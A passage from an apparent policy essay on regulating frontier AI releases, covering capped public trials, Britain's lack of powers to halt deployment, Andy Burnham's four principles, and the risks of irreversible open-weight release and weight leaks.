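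In the model, the best size for a trial depends on the value of what it might reveal, divided by the cost of exposing more people. For one convenient choice of the other numbers:

> Share of the population in the trial = (½ × value-to-cost ratio)²

If the regulator puts the ratio at 0.4, it wants 4% of the population in the trial. A developer that puts it at 1.2 would choose 36%, and one that puts it at 0.8 would choose 16%. If the two developers differ only in how much they expect to gain from the information, a tax high enough to bring the first down to 4% would push the second below 2%. With a 4% cap, both would run 4% trials because each wants a larger one, and the regulator can set the cap without knowing what either developer believes.

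A cap also restrains a developer that is honestly mistaken about its system, unlike the licences in Singh and colleagues' work, and it isn't meant to reveal the developer's type. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the trial as a way to produce information that neither side has. They note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted "sandboxes", which let firms try new products on a limited number of customers. Manski proposed similar limited licences to sell a drug while its trials continue.

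In the model, this policy achieves the best outcome as judged by the regulator's own beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, its trials will be too small. The model also has only one developer, so there is no race. With competitors, the regulator may learn less. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) summarise a result by Callander and Li in which competition makes it harder for regulators to get reliable information from better-informed firms, so regulators approve fewer beneficial innovations.

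Harm in the model grows in proportion to the number of users, which is a larger problem for the invented case. That assumption suits a system that spreads misinformation better than one that might explain how to make a pathogen, where a single user could do nearly all the damage. A random 4% of the population would be a very poor group for that trial. The regulator should instead choose users it has reason to trust and rely on testers to imitate those it doesn't trust.

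### Britain's missing power to stop a release

The two-stage policy requires a regulator that can demand evidence before release and order a withdrawal afterwards. The European Commission has corrective powers of this kind. The UK has no legislation for frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the developer and the public body disagree about safety.

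The committee identifies ten gaps and calls on the government to close them. They include a lack of safety evidence before release, of independent verification of developers' claims, and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Without these, a regulator would have no agreed figures to put in a loss table. It argues that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament. It suggests that a legal duty on developers to prevent harm may be needed alongside rules for known risks. It also considers safety a condition of growth, reasoning that people will not adopt AI they do not trust.

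In September, before the report came out, the AI minister Narayan (2026) had written to the committee that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned him in Parliament. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he set out four principles:

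- Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong, and intervene.
- Developers should be open about what they know and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage risks.
- AI should do as much good as possible, with powerful models in the hands of good actors.

Burnham presented these as the start of an international conversation ahead of the UK's G20 presidency, and they were not a formal reply to the report. Byrne welcomed them as echoing the report's principles. The first and third would support a power to stop a release and a requirement for evidence beforehand, but Burnham did not say which body would intervene or promise a law allowing it to. He said people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed.

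### When release cannot be undone

Staged release works only if the regulator can halt it after it starts. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw access, add safeguards or cut off a suspicious customer. Once it publishes the model's weights, however, anyone can download a copy, remove the refusals and keep using it whatever the regulator later decides. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case that gives no weight to the second period, when the regulator could otherwise act on what it learned in the first. The regulator then permits release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and has no reason to test the model on the public because it couldn't act on the results.

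Staged release, which gives the weights to a small group first, doesn't avoid the problem if someone might leak them. Suppose a leak turns an unsafe staged release, with a loss of 30, into an unsafe full release, with a loss of 100. If the chance that the model is unsafe is between 7% and 41%, the worst-case rule switches from staged release to refusal once the chance of a leak passes about 19%. When the chance of a leak is above about 46%, staged release never has the lowest expected loss, however likely the model is to be unsafe. The regret rule still selects it until the chance of a leak reaches about 53%.

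The developer could instead offer the model through its servers first and publish the weights later. It could then still withdraw the model during the first stage, but ordinary customers' use wouldn't show what people could do after retraining it. The regulator would need testers who are allowed to retrain the model, and should treat publishing the weights as a new decision with a heavier burden of proof. Withdrawing the model from the servers would stop further answers, but it couldn't recall instructions for making a pathogen that the model had already given to someone.

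A national regulator may not get to decide whether a model is released. The Commons committee lists safeguards for irreversible release among its ten gaps, but it also notes that developers outside the UK's jurisdiction produce most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers are increasingly releasing theirs with open weights. If an equally capable model is already free to download, refusing the invented developer's model prevents much less harm, so the 5 assigned to refusing an unsafe model should be much closer to the 100 assigned to releasing it.
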